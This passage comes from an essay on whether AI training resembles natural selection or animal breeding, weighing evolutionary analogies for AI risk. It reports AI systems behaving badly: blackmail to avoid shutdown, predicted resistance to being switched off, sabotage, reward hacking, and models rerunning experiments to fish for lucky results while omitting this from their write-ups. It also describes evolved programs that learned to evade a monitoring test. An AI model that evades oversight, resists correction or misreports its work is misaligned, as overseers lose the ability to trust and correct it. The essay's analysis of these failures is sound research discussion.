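The human case is ambiguous. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* observes that sucralose may even bring people closer to what selection favoured, by sparing them sugar's harm to health and fertility. Human motives have not been disastrous for human genes so far, but people still need genes to have children. If they could move their children's minds into silicon, as in Soares's thought experiment, many might abandon their genes without regret.

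Premises 1 to 3 therefore hold, as long as we don't treat modern people as finished minds in a new setting. Premise 4 holds in its modest form, which is enough for the weak conclusion. Premises 6 and 7 remain open, and most of the disagreement about the danger comes from them. MacAskill, for example, accepts that an AI's motives may differ from its training objective, but puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1% to 10%.

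Someone who was 95% sure of the weak conclusion, 60% sure of premise 6 if the weak conclusion was true, and 60% sure of premise 7 if both were true would put the chance of disaster by this route at 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 34%. To reach 95%, they would need to average more than 98% confidence across the three steps. Human evolution can't justify that much confidence in premises 6 and 7, because selection had no developers trying to correct its results and has never produced a mind as powerful as the one in the argument.

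## Is training an AI more like breeding animals?

In animal breeding, unlike in natural selection, a farmer decides which animals may breed, looks at their offspring and decides again. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, thinks this makes breeding a better comparison for AI training than natural selection. He argues this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster.

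Christiano imagines breeding people for friendliness and for corrigibility, a willingness to let others correct them. He thinks they would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme carefully, he expects it would break down only far beyond current human abilities. He states most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky without argument and calls the conclusion tentative. He also agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity.

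A rule that breeders use gives some support to the first claim. In each generation, a trait's average rises by its heritability times the gap between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's. Suppose friendliness is 40% heritable and only the friendliest fifth of people have children. If friendliness follows a bell curve, those parents average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the next generation's average rises by 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56 standard deviations. If genetic variation didn't run out, the average person after five generations would be friendlier than 99.7% of people are now.

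But breeders can select only for what they can measure, such as how friendly people seem in a test. If test scores and real friendliness are equally heritable but have a genetic correlation of 0.5, friendliness rises only half as fast as the scores. If the correlation is negative, people become less friendly as their scores improve, and something like this has happened to hens.

### Hens and beetles

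Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death. A hen that bullies the others may lay more eggs herself, so a breeder who chooses the best layers may also be choosing bullies. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, calculate a hen's full value for breeding as the effect of her genes on her own output, plus their effect on each cage-mate multiplied by the number of cage-mates. If a genetic variant makes its carrier lay five more eggs but makes each of 11 cage-mates lay one fewer, its total effect is 5 − 11 = −6 eggs. Choosing the best layers spreads this variant even though it reduces the total number of eggs.

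*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* reports an experiment, begun in 1982, in which Muir selected whole cages of hens instead. He housed hens with the same father together, and kept or rejected each family as a group. Between the second and sixth generations, the yearly death rate fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as among unselected hens living alone. Eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237 a year, mainly because the hens survived about twice as long.

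Muir kept his unselected hens in single cages, so better conditions in the shared cages could explain part of the improvement. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) reports a fairer test, which put three lines in the same kinds of cage. One was a commercial line whose breeders had spent about 20 more years selecting for output in single-bird cages.

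| Line of hens | Egg output in single cages | Deaths by 58 weeks in cages of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial line, selected in single cages | Highest | 89% |
| Line selected by whole cages | Middle | 20% |
| Unselected line | Lowest | 54% |

In the cages of 12, the group-selected hens laid the most. Commercial farms trim beaks and dim lights to reduce pecking, and the researchers did neither, so the death rates would have been lower on a farm. Even so, the commercial breeders had succeeded by their own measure while making their hens much worse at living together.

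Developers who train and test AI agents one at a time could make the same mistake. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave each of about 1,200 agents its own computing environment, but the agents found a system they could all reach and used it as a message board (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, *Alignment by Socialization*, 2026).

Selecting for the right thing can also be difficult in practice. Ellen and colleagues describe selecting hens for survival over six generations at a commercial breeding company. In the three generations with an unselected group for comparison, the selected hens lived 13 days longer, 12 days less and 19 days longer than the unselected ones. The breeders had to choose parents before they knew how long most of the birds' relatives would live. Conditions also affected survival, which differed by 20% between two locations that housed hens of the same generation.

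An experiment on flour beetles shows that a breeder can hit a target by unwelcome means. In the 1970s, Michael Wade selected whole populations of beetles, some for large numbers and others for small. After nine rounds, the populations selected for large numbers averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small numbers averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Wade found that the small populations had become more cannibalistic, among other changes. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards had argued in 1962 that competition between groups leads animals to restrain their own breeding. Eating the neighbours' young keeps numbers down as effectively as such restraint, and it also provides the cannibal with food.

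### Evolution inside a computer

Programs that evolve in a computer have even more ways to meet a target. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected researchers' stories about this in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, Westley Weimer used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program, and scored each version by whether the numbers in its output were in order. One version returned an empty list, which met the target because it had no numbers to be out of order.

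Peter Krčah wanted simulated creatures that could jump, so he measured the height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then measured the height reached by the part that started closest to the ground, and creatures evolved that somersaulted to swing this part into the air.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the programs began to speed up again. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs.

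Ofria changed the test inputs to resemble those of the main environment. The programs then evolved to randomly skip the tasks that sped up copying, so many passed the test and copied themselves faster afterwards. He solved the problem by monitoring their copying speed in the main environment.

Lehman and colleagues chose these stories because they were surprising, so the stories don't show how often such things happen. The researchers also noticed what had gone wrong, and could often correct it. Still, Ofria's programs evolved to pass his test through selection alone, without understanding tests or Ofria. This was possible because the test differed from their normal environment.

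### Foxes and dogs

Breeding for temperament has gone better. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness at a Soviet research institute in Siberia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in 1999 that they usually let no more than 5% of males and about 20% of females breed. They didn't train the foxes, and they limited the animals' contact with people. The tamest class, foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70% to 80% by the late 1990s.

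The foxes became famous partly because some also had floppy ears, curly tails and patches of white fur, and many biologists concluded that selecting for tameness alone had produced these features. Kathryn Lord and colleagues (2020) traced the foxes to Canadian fur farms, which had bred them since the 19th century. Photographs from the 1920s show that some Canadian farm foxes were already friendly and spotted. Belyaev therefore didn't start with wild animals, and the claim about ears and coats is weaker. There is still good evidence that the foxes' behaviour changed greatly under his selection.

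Selection can also have welcome side effects. Brian Hare and colleagues (2005) found that tame fox pups were about as good as dog puppies at using human gestures to find hidden food, and better than ordinary farm foxes, although nobody had selected the foxes for this ability.

Dogs have had much longer to adapt to people. They killed an average of 43 people a year in the United States between 2011 and 2021, according to official figures. With roughly 80 million dogs in the country, that is about one death a year for every two million dogs. Bites are far more common, at about 4.5 million a year by an older estimate. Breeding has made dogs very unlikely to kill people, but not entirely safe.

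Breeding hasn't made dogs uniform in behaviour either. Kathleen Morrill and colleagues (2022) surveyed the owners of more than 18,000 dogs and found that breed accounted for only about 9% of the differences in behaviour between individuals. But modern breeders have selected mostly for appearance, so the survey is weak evidence of how uniform dogs would be if breeders had concentrated on temperament.

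One defender of the breeding comparison argues that dogs are a better guide to AI than people who use contraception. Breeders selected dogs for behaving well in surroundings people made, so it would be odd to criticise dogs for failing to maximise their fitness everywhere. Similarly, the defender argues, we should ask whether a trained AI does what its developers want rather than whether it pursues reward in every possible situation.

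The same writer thinks developers are better placed than breeders, who have to wait for useful variants and can't put an idea such as human welfare into a dog's genome. Developers are also better placed than parents, who can't control whether a child's brain finds bullying pleasant.

But even this writer doubts that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology would be safe. It might love its owners and still replace them with artificial owners who played with it and looked after it better. If dogs became this capable gradually, breeders would have time to select for deeper concern for people. Developers could similarly train an AI's abilities and motives together, stopping often to check the results.

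### Would friendliness survive new powers?

Breeders have never tested a tame animal by giving it far more power. A dog depends on its owner for food and can't design an owner it would like better. An AI that moves from answering questions to running an economy would gain many new ways to get what it wants, as people did when they learned to build factories that make sweets. A convincing test would be hard to arrange, because a capable AI might not believe that anyone had really put it in charge. The same problem arises with Bensinger's general, whose army grows by one soldier a day.

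Christiano answers that no foreseeable method of building AI requires a single huge leap in intelligence. Developers can keep training as abilities increase, and use nearly as capable AI systems to help supervise each new one. This is a good answer to concerns about growing ability, but it is weaker on what an AI might do with new opportunities, because an AI can't practise having power over everyone unless somebody gives it that power.

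A colleague of Soares and Yudkowsky objects that selection controls only what it tests. Tigers look bright orange to humans, but their coats still camouflage them from deer, which can't easily distinguish orange from green. Developers may similarly fail to notice traits that become important later. A breeder also starts from a familiar animal and changes it a little at a time, while a neural network could in principle turn out in many more ways.

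A critic replied that training doesn't pick at random from everything a network could become, because networks tend to learn simple solutions that fit their examples. Developers can also supply billions of examples, far more guidance than any breeder can give. This is a fair correction, but the result still depends on which examples developers choose. The commercial hens did badly in groups because their breeders had measured them alone, and taking more measurements of hens kept alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

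### Do AI systems evolve in the wild?

The breeding comparison also assumes the breeder stays in charge. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition may take over from the breeder. AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection, because they differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and successful ones spread. Hendrycks expects companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI to outcompete those that don't. He thinks this will favour systems that gain influence and deceive people when doing so helps them spread.

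The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* that selection by people with foresight is closer to domestication than to natural selection. Customers usually want obedient, reliable products, so even ruthless competition might favour docile AI. The two philosophers agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they went feral, copying themselves and competing without human supervision. An article published by Human Progress also calls domestication the better comparison, though it describes markets weeding out unsuccessful AI systems.

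Boudry and Friederich are right that competition doesn't have to favour selfishness, but customers don't always choose what is good for them or for anyone else. People kept buying flat-faced bulldogs and pugs even though breeding for flat faces made it hard for the dogs to breathe. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew its chatbot model GPT-4o, then brought it back for paying customers within days because users missed it. A few months earlier, the company had undone an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered people too much.

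Three mathematical studies from 2026 examine when selection would favour AI that behaves well. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates selection using imperfect tests. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a test score and a true value to the world. Models with better scores are more likely to be copied. Some beliefs are good and score well, some are nearly neutral and score poorly, and some, called deceptive, score well but do harm.

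When the deceptive group supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. These figures overstate the rise, because the final count includes any harmful belief that scores well, even one from the other two groups. But the deceptive share could really increase even if deceptive beliefs score no better than good ones. If a population starts with 10% deceptive, 45% neutral and 45% good beliefs, and selection removes all the neutral ones, the deceptive share rises to 10/55, or 18%.

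Stronger selection made little difference to the outcome. Deception fell substantially only when Eicher combined mutation with new test questions and evaluators who became better at recognising true value. The simulation assumes that real harm never affects which models people copy, so it leaves out the complaints, lawsuits and lost customers that a harmful product can cause.

Brennan and colleagues consider what an environment rewards. Many copies of an AI agent face the same choice between completing a task and obeying a rule. In 80% of generations, the copies that complete the task multiply and the others vanish, and in the remaining 20% the reverse happens. If every copy always completes the task, they all vanish the first time the environment rewards obedience. If a share f of the copies complete the task, their long-run growth depends on

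0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f),

which is highest when f is 0.8. Selection therefore favours agents that match how often the environment rewards each choice.

An agent can also learn these proportions from experience with people. Suppose an agent has seen 100 cases, people rewarded obedience in 90 of them, and it now obeys 90% of the time. If its developers then reward it only for completing tasks, its obedience will fall to 50% after 80 more cases. If it had first seen 1,000 cases with people in the same proportion, the fall would take 800 more. If it remembered only its latest 50 cases, the fall would take about 22. The agent would break the rule more often well before its obedience fell to 50%.

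In this model every copy faces the same conditions at once, and one wrong choice eliminates it. Companies rarely withdraw an AI system after one mistake, so real selection would usually be gentler. The model produces bad conduct just as readily if people reward it.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether people will continue to reward good conduct. Copies of an AI share software and data centres, so many of them can fail at once, and people then decide which ones to restore. Helping people takes resources that an AI could have used to copy itself, but if people favour systems that have helped them, it improves the AI's chances of being restored.

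Selection favours helpfulness in this model only if people are accurate enough in choosing which systems to restore and the systems can't easily restore themselves. Either condition can fail. AI systems may become better at repairing themselves, or so numerous that human help is spread too thinly. People may also leave the work of evaluating AI to others, since everyone benefits from it whether or not they contribute. If evaluators make mistakes, strong penalties can favour systems that hide bad behaviour. Even where some helpfulness survives, it may not be enough to keep the human population from declining.

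In the model, human decline also weakens AI systems that can't restore themselves at all, which prevents them from driving people to extinction. GPT-4o's return suggests that accurate choice may now be the weaker of the two conditions, because users can bring back a system for being pleasant. Lo and Zhao also model the loss of careful evaluation as natural selection among humans, which would take many generations, but a company trying to save money could stop evaluating its systems properly within a year.

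## Does the human leap in ability foretell a leap in AI?

Christiano's plan to retrain AI as its abilities grow works only if developers can keep up with that growth. Natural selection did not keep up with the growth in human abilities. People went from stone tools to landing on the Moon with very little change in their brains. Some writers expect AI to make a similar leap, and doubt that it would still behave well afterwards.

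### The sharp left turn

Soares named this leap the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some developer will eventually build an AI that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, though it was never trained on its most impressive feats. His precedent is humans, who reached the Moon using abilities that had evolved for other purposes, without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

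Becoming able to reason about fitness didn't make people pursue it. Soares also predicts a similar gap in AI, with good behaviour falling behind abilities.

Soares imagines developers who train an AI in video games to let certain characters switch it off. They find that it also answers moral questions well, and conclude that alignment is easy. When the AI's abilities then leap, it still avoids wishful thinking, as it was trained to, but it starts to resist being switched off because staying on helps with almost any goal.

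He expects this difference because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing comparable pulls an AI towards the goals its developers prefer. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in a passage quoted in *Sharp left turn discourse*. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which training corrects, but a wrong goal goes uncorrected as long as it produces the right behaviour in training.

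The leap in AI need not involve an AI that redesigns itself, since humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. Soares states much of this without arguing for it. He expects little further warning, so he concedes that sceptics will probably remain sceptical until it is too late.

### What culture preserved

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope explains the human leap in a way that wouldn't apply to AI. An animal learns all its life, but its offspring inherit only its genes, and selection changes a population's genes slightly in each generation. Humans began to pass on what they had learned by teaching their children, who could then add to it.

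Pope estimates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic change. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn passes into culture, culture still gains about 120,000 updates per generation.

The inputs are guesses, and the estimate treats a half-second of learning in one brain as equal to a generation of selection on a whole population. Pope thinks the brain's update is probably better. But even if it were worth only a thousandth of a generation of selection, culture would still be about 120 times faster, so the conclusion can hold despite large errors.

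On this account, the human leap in ability did not require a sudden improvement in brains. Brains had been improving steadily and learned far faster than genomes could change, but what each individual learned was lost at death. Culture let later generations keep that learning and build on it.

### Is there a similar reserve in AI training?

Pope argues that the human leap in ability does not foretell a leap in AI. A developer who copied evolution would divide the available computing power among millions of small models, let each learn for a lifetime, delete them, and then slightly adjust the design of the next batch. Real developers put most of their computing power into one large training run. Researchers have tried training models to be good learners by putting a second learning process inside the first. One such method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power for the inner process as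 for the outer one, but later researchers got about the same results after removing almost all of the inner process.

Developers train each new model from scratch, which wastes some earlier work. But each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If the factor is four, all the earlier models together used a third as much as the newest one (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on). Recovering all of that would help, but the gain would be far smaller than 100,000-fold.

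This calculation leaves out what language models learn during conversations and then lose. Developers can recover some of this, for example by letting a model save notes or by training its successor on its best work. How much they could gain depends on how much of that learning is worth keeping, which Pope doesn't estimate.

### Did culture cause the human leap?

Other animals, such as orangutans, also learn from their elders, and monkeys have mirror neurons, which might help them imitate. Critics of Pope ask why, if passing on knowledge is so valuable, selection did so little to increase it in species that already had ways to do it. Perhaps something else, such as fire or language, came first and made it worthwhile to pass on more. Or culture may have begun by chance and set off a second search, in which ideas competed and spread much as genes do. If a small discovery can have such large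 effects, a leap in AI is harder to rule out.

One answer is that imitation conveys much less than speech, and that animals rarely improve on what they inherit. A beaver may benefit from its parents' dam, but it doesn't study the dam and build a better one. This supports a narrower version of Pope's explanation, in which humans were unusual for building on what earlier generations had learned, rather than simply for passing learning on.

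In *Sharp left turn discourse*, Byrnes argues that this process requires people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. He thinks Pope explains the sharing but omits the rest. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell which ideas make sense. At the time, Byrnes judged that publicly available AI models couldn't yet select ideas and build on them in a lasting way. An AI that could do so might go far beyond human knowledge without the kind of reserve Pope describes.

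### Can an explained case still be evidence?

Pope argues that if we know what caused the human leap, and that cause is absent from AI development, we should stop using the leap to predict AI progress. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argues that we would surely worry less about AI if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously pursued fitness, so since the opposite happened, we should worry more.

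Pope replies that the human leap is evidence of a general tendency toward such leaps only if it would have been less likely without that tendency. He thinks cultural transmission made the leap almost certain either way.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose someone starts with a 30% probability that powerful optimisers generally produce such leaps. If they are certain of Pope's explanation, the human case leaves the figure at 30%. If they are only 70% sure of it, and think the leap would otherwise have required a general tendency, the figure rises to

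0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 38%.

Pope's logic is right, but the doubts about culture mean that the human leap is still some evidence for a leap in AI, though too weak to support a confident forecast.

### AI that helps to build AI

Pope allowed that AI might progress very quickly by two other routes. AI systems could contribute to AI research, or they could seek out new data to learn from, for instance by running biology experiments. He expected either route to be less abrupt than the human leap. Mowshowitz thought both were much like culture, since people also work out how to teach one another and create material to teach from.

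The first route is now in use. Managers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimate that Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code as they had before they used coding agents, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had raised their output fourfold, and the company thought the true figure was a little lower.

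More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at whether the models themselves were improving faster. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was also confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

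The main published evidence for an acceleration in AI is an index that combines many test scores. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

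Outsiders can't check the rest of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The abilities AI research requires are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

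If the estimate is right, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power is still growing at the same rate. For overall progress to be twice as fast, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

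Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two count equally and progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling progress through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times as much at the start of the acceleration, and perhaps ten times now, because the easiest improvements have already been made. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

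It would take about 17 doublings to reach the 100,000-fold difference in Pope's estimate. That would take 17 years at one doubling a year, but less than two years if the first took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. So far, the acceleration fits Pope's expectation of a less abrupt change, though it could still compound.

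### What AI couldn't invent

AI can speed up human researchers without being able to replace them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on specialised chips, without internet access, and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training on text. It compared their results with a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced this method.

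Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure was 15% with equal training time and only the legitimate improvements counted. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both models reran almost identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely, and their records show they knew this. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out.

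Two newer models had probably learned about the human method in training, but they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by rebuilding part of the method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. These models therefore had difficulty both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

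The test covered a single research problem, and Owen and Bye stress that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. The result is compatible with METR's because people at Anthropic still choose many of the problems and judge the answers. In Byrnes's terms, the models in Epoch AI's test could generate ideas but were poor at selecting them. They kept lucky results that a careful researcher would have thrown out.

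### Would alignment keep up?

These studies measure ability, so they can't test the half of Soares's prediction about motives. Pope expected alignment methods to keep working as AI research sped up. He compared eight of these methods with eleven recent advances in ability and expected none of the advances to ruin any of the methods, although the researchers behind the advances hadn't been trying to protect the methods. Mowshowitz accepts this as some evidence. But the systems were all of roughly similar ability, and Soares predicts that the methods will fail when AI becomes much more capable. Byrnes, who is mostly pessimistic, thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of human supervision.

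The human precedent is weaker evidence about how a leap in ability would affect an AI's motives than about the speed of a leap, because people's new abilities exposed a mismatch between their motives and fitness that already existed. It therefore supports the worry that a leap could reveal an AI's existing faults, but gives less reason to think that a leap would corrupt an AI whose motives were already good.

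Faster progress needn't mean immediate danger, either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

But speed does affect how much time developers have to find faults. If abilities grow twice as fast, developers have half as long to test one level of ability before the next arrives. AI could help them test faster, as Christiano hopes. However, Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result by hand because the models' own reports were misleading, and developers who used such models to test newer ones would have to do the same.

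## What goals do trained AI systems turn out to have?

Researchers can test these arguments more directly on AI systems than on humans, hens or foxes, because they can train a system, change its circumstances and see what it pursues. If training resembles natural selection, a system should acquire motives that were only correlated with high scores in training, and keep following them when they no longer lead to high scores. If training resembles careful breeding, a system should keep the traits its developers selected for, at least in conditions like those they tested, and go wrong mainly where they measured the wrong thing.

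### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play the game for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They rewarded the network only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When they moved the coin, the network still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skills in new circumstances but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

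An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often. In a later experiment, reported in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that had practised on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of a program's path through a grid to tell a wrong goal from incompetence. Either the program was heading for some square, or it was following fixed responses without a goal. When they moved the target and the program went to the old location, its path was roughly eight million times as probable if it was heading for a square as if it was following fixed responses. Fixed responses were the better explanation for another program, which had memorised its moves and got stuck when it started somewhere new.

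The comparison with evolution predicts the coin result, but the agent's behaviour was easy to correct. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels improved it greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Correction was harder in mazes, where a simulated mouse that had learned to find cheese in the top right-hand corner kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. As in breeding, developers can separate two goals if they know what both goals are.

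In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the screen displayed in a corner. People's taste for sugar has a similar history, because sugar was worth seeking when it was scarce. Langosco and colleagues also make the comparison with evolution, and suggest that agents learn substitute goals because these are simpler than the real goal or bring more frequent feedback.

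The coin agent didn't have one consistent goal, either. One part of it chose actions, while another estimated how much reward was coming and helped to train the first. The estimating part assigned a high value to the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to that value. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. A simple habit of moving right would produce the same behaviour, so none of this required an inner optimiser.

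### Teaching a language model to behave

Language models' failures may also come from their early training on human writing. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios, for example to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude did this.

They concluded that Claude's training had not accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of conversations, which left it unprepared for situations where it could act on its own. They think it treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems often do in science fiction. In one test, it misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the misconduct, and so did further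 reinforcement learning.

Neither comparison predicts this cause. Evolution has no counterpart to training on text about other minds before selection begins. The closest parallel in breeding is the traits of the animals a breeder starts with. For example, some ancestors of Belyaev's foxes were already friendly.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of training data on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured misconduct in three fictional scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

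| Additional training data | Size | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test, although the advice only showed Claude talking to a person, not acting alone. Claude had drafted the advice and then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out this revision, the misconduct rate was 19%, so the quality of the reasoning mattered more than the subject.

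The two kinds of data differed more in their effects beyond the tests. Training on the advice reduced misconduct in broader audits, but training on test-like dilemmas did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This resembles the case of the commercial hens, which did well only where breeders had measured them. Training on the advice is more like selecting foxes for tameness, which also made them better at reading human gestures.

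Developers can also influence what a model learns from its training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they should behave, followed by identical alignment training, and found that the models could end up with different values. The researchers produced this difference deliberately, whereas in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations prey acquired opposite attitudes under identical rules by chance.

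AI agents can now do some of the work of correcting faults in trained models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These results support the comparison between training and selective breeding, but the study covered only faults that researchers already knew how to measure.

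Other faults are harder to deal with. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies how models work inside, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice data, which was the best of many datasets that Kutasov and colleagues tried. Their first attempt, using correct but poorly explained behaviour, hardly worked even on similar dilemmas.

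*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in new scenarios, a year after the blackmail tests. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its pre-release audits failed to warn it of serious misalignment that it later studied after cybersecurity incidents. An animal breeder would similarly miss any trait that didn't appear while the animals were in the pen.

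### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend, as the sorting program did when it returned an empty list. It differs from running past the coin because a successful hack gets a high score.

Models that learn one narrow kind of misbehaviour can begin to misbehave in other ways. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code started giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In November of that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on the company's real coding tasks, known as reward hacking, also began to misbehave more widely, including by sabotaging safety research. The misbehaviour could also depend on context, and one model cheated in coding but behaved well in conversation.

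At the UK's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom studied whether models that learn to cheat go on to more serious misconduct (*Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, 2026). Their evidence for this effect is weaker, because misconduct was rare in all but one of their tests and their estimates were imprecise. An Anthropic study from August 2026 again found the effect, according to a Ukrainian news report (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

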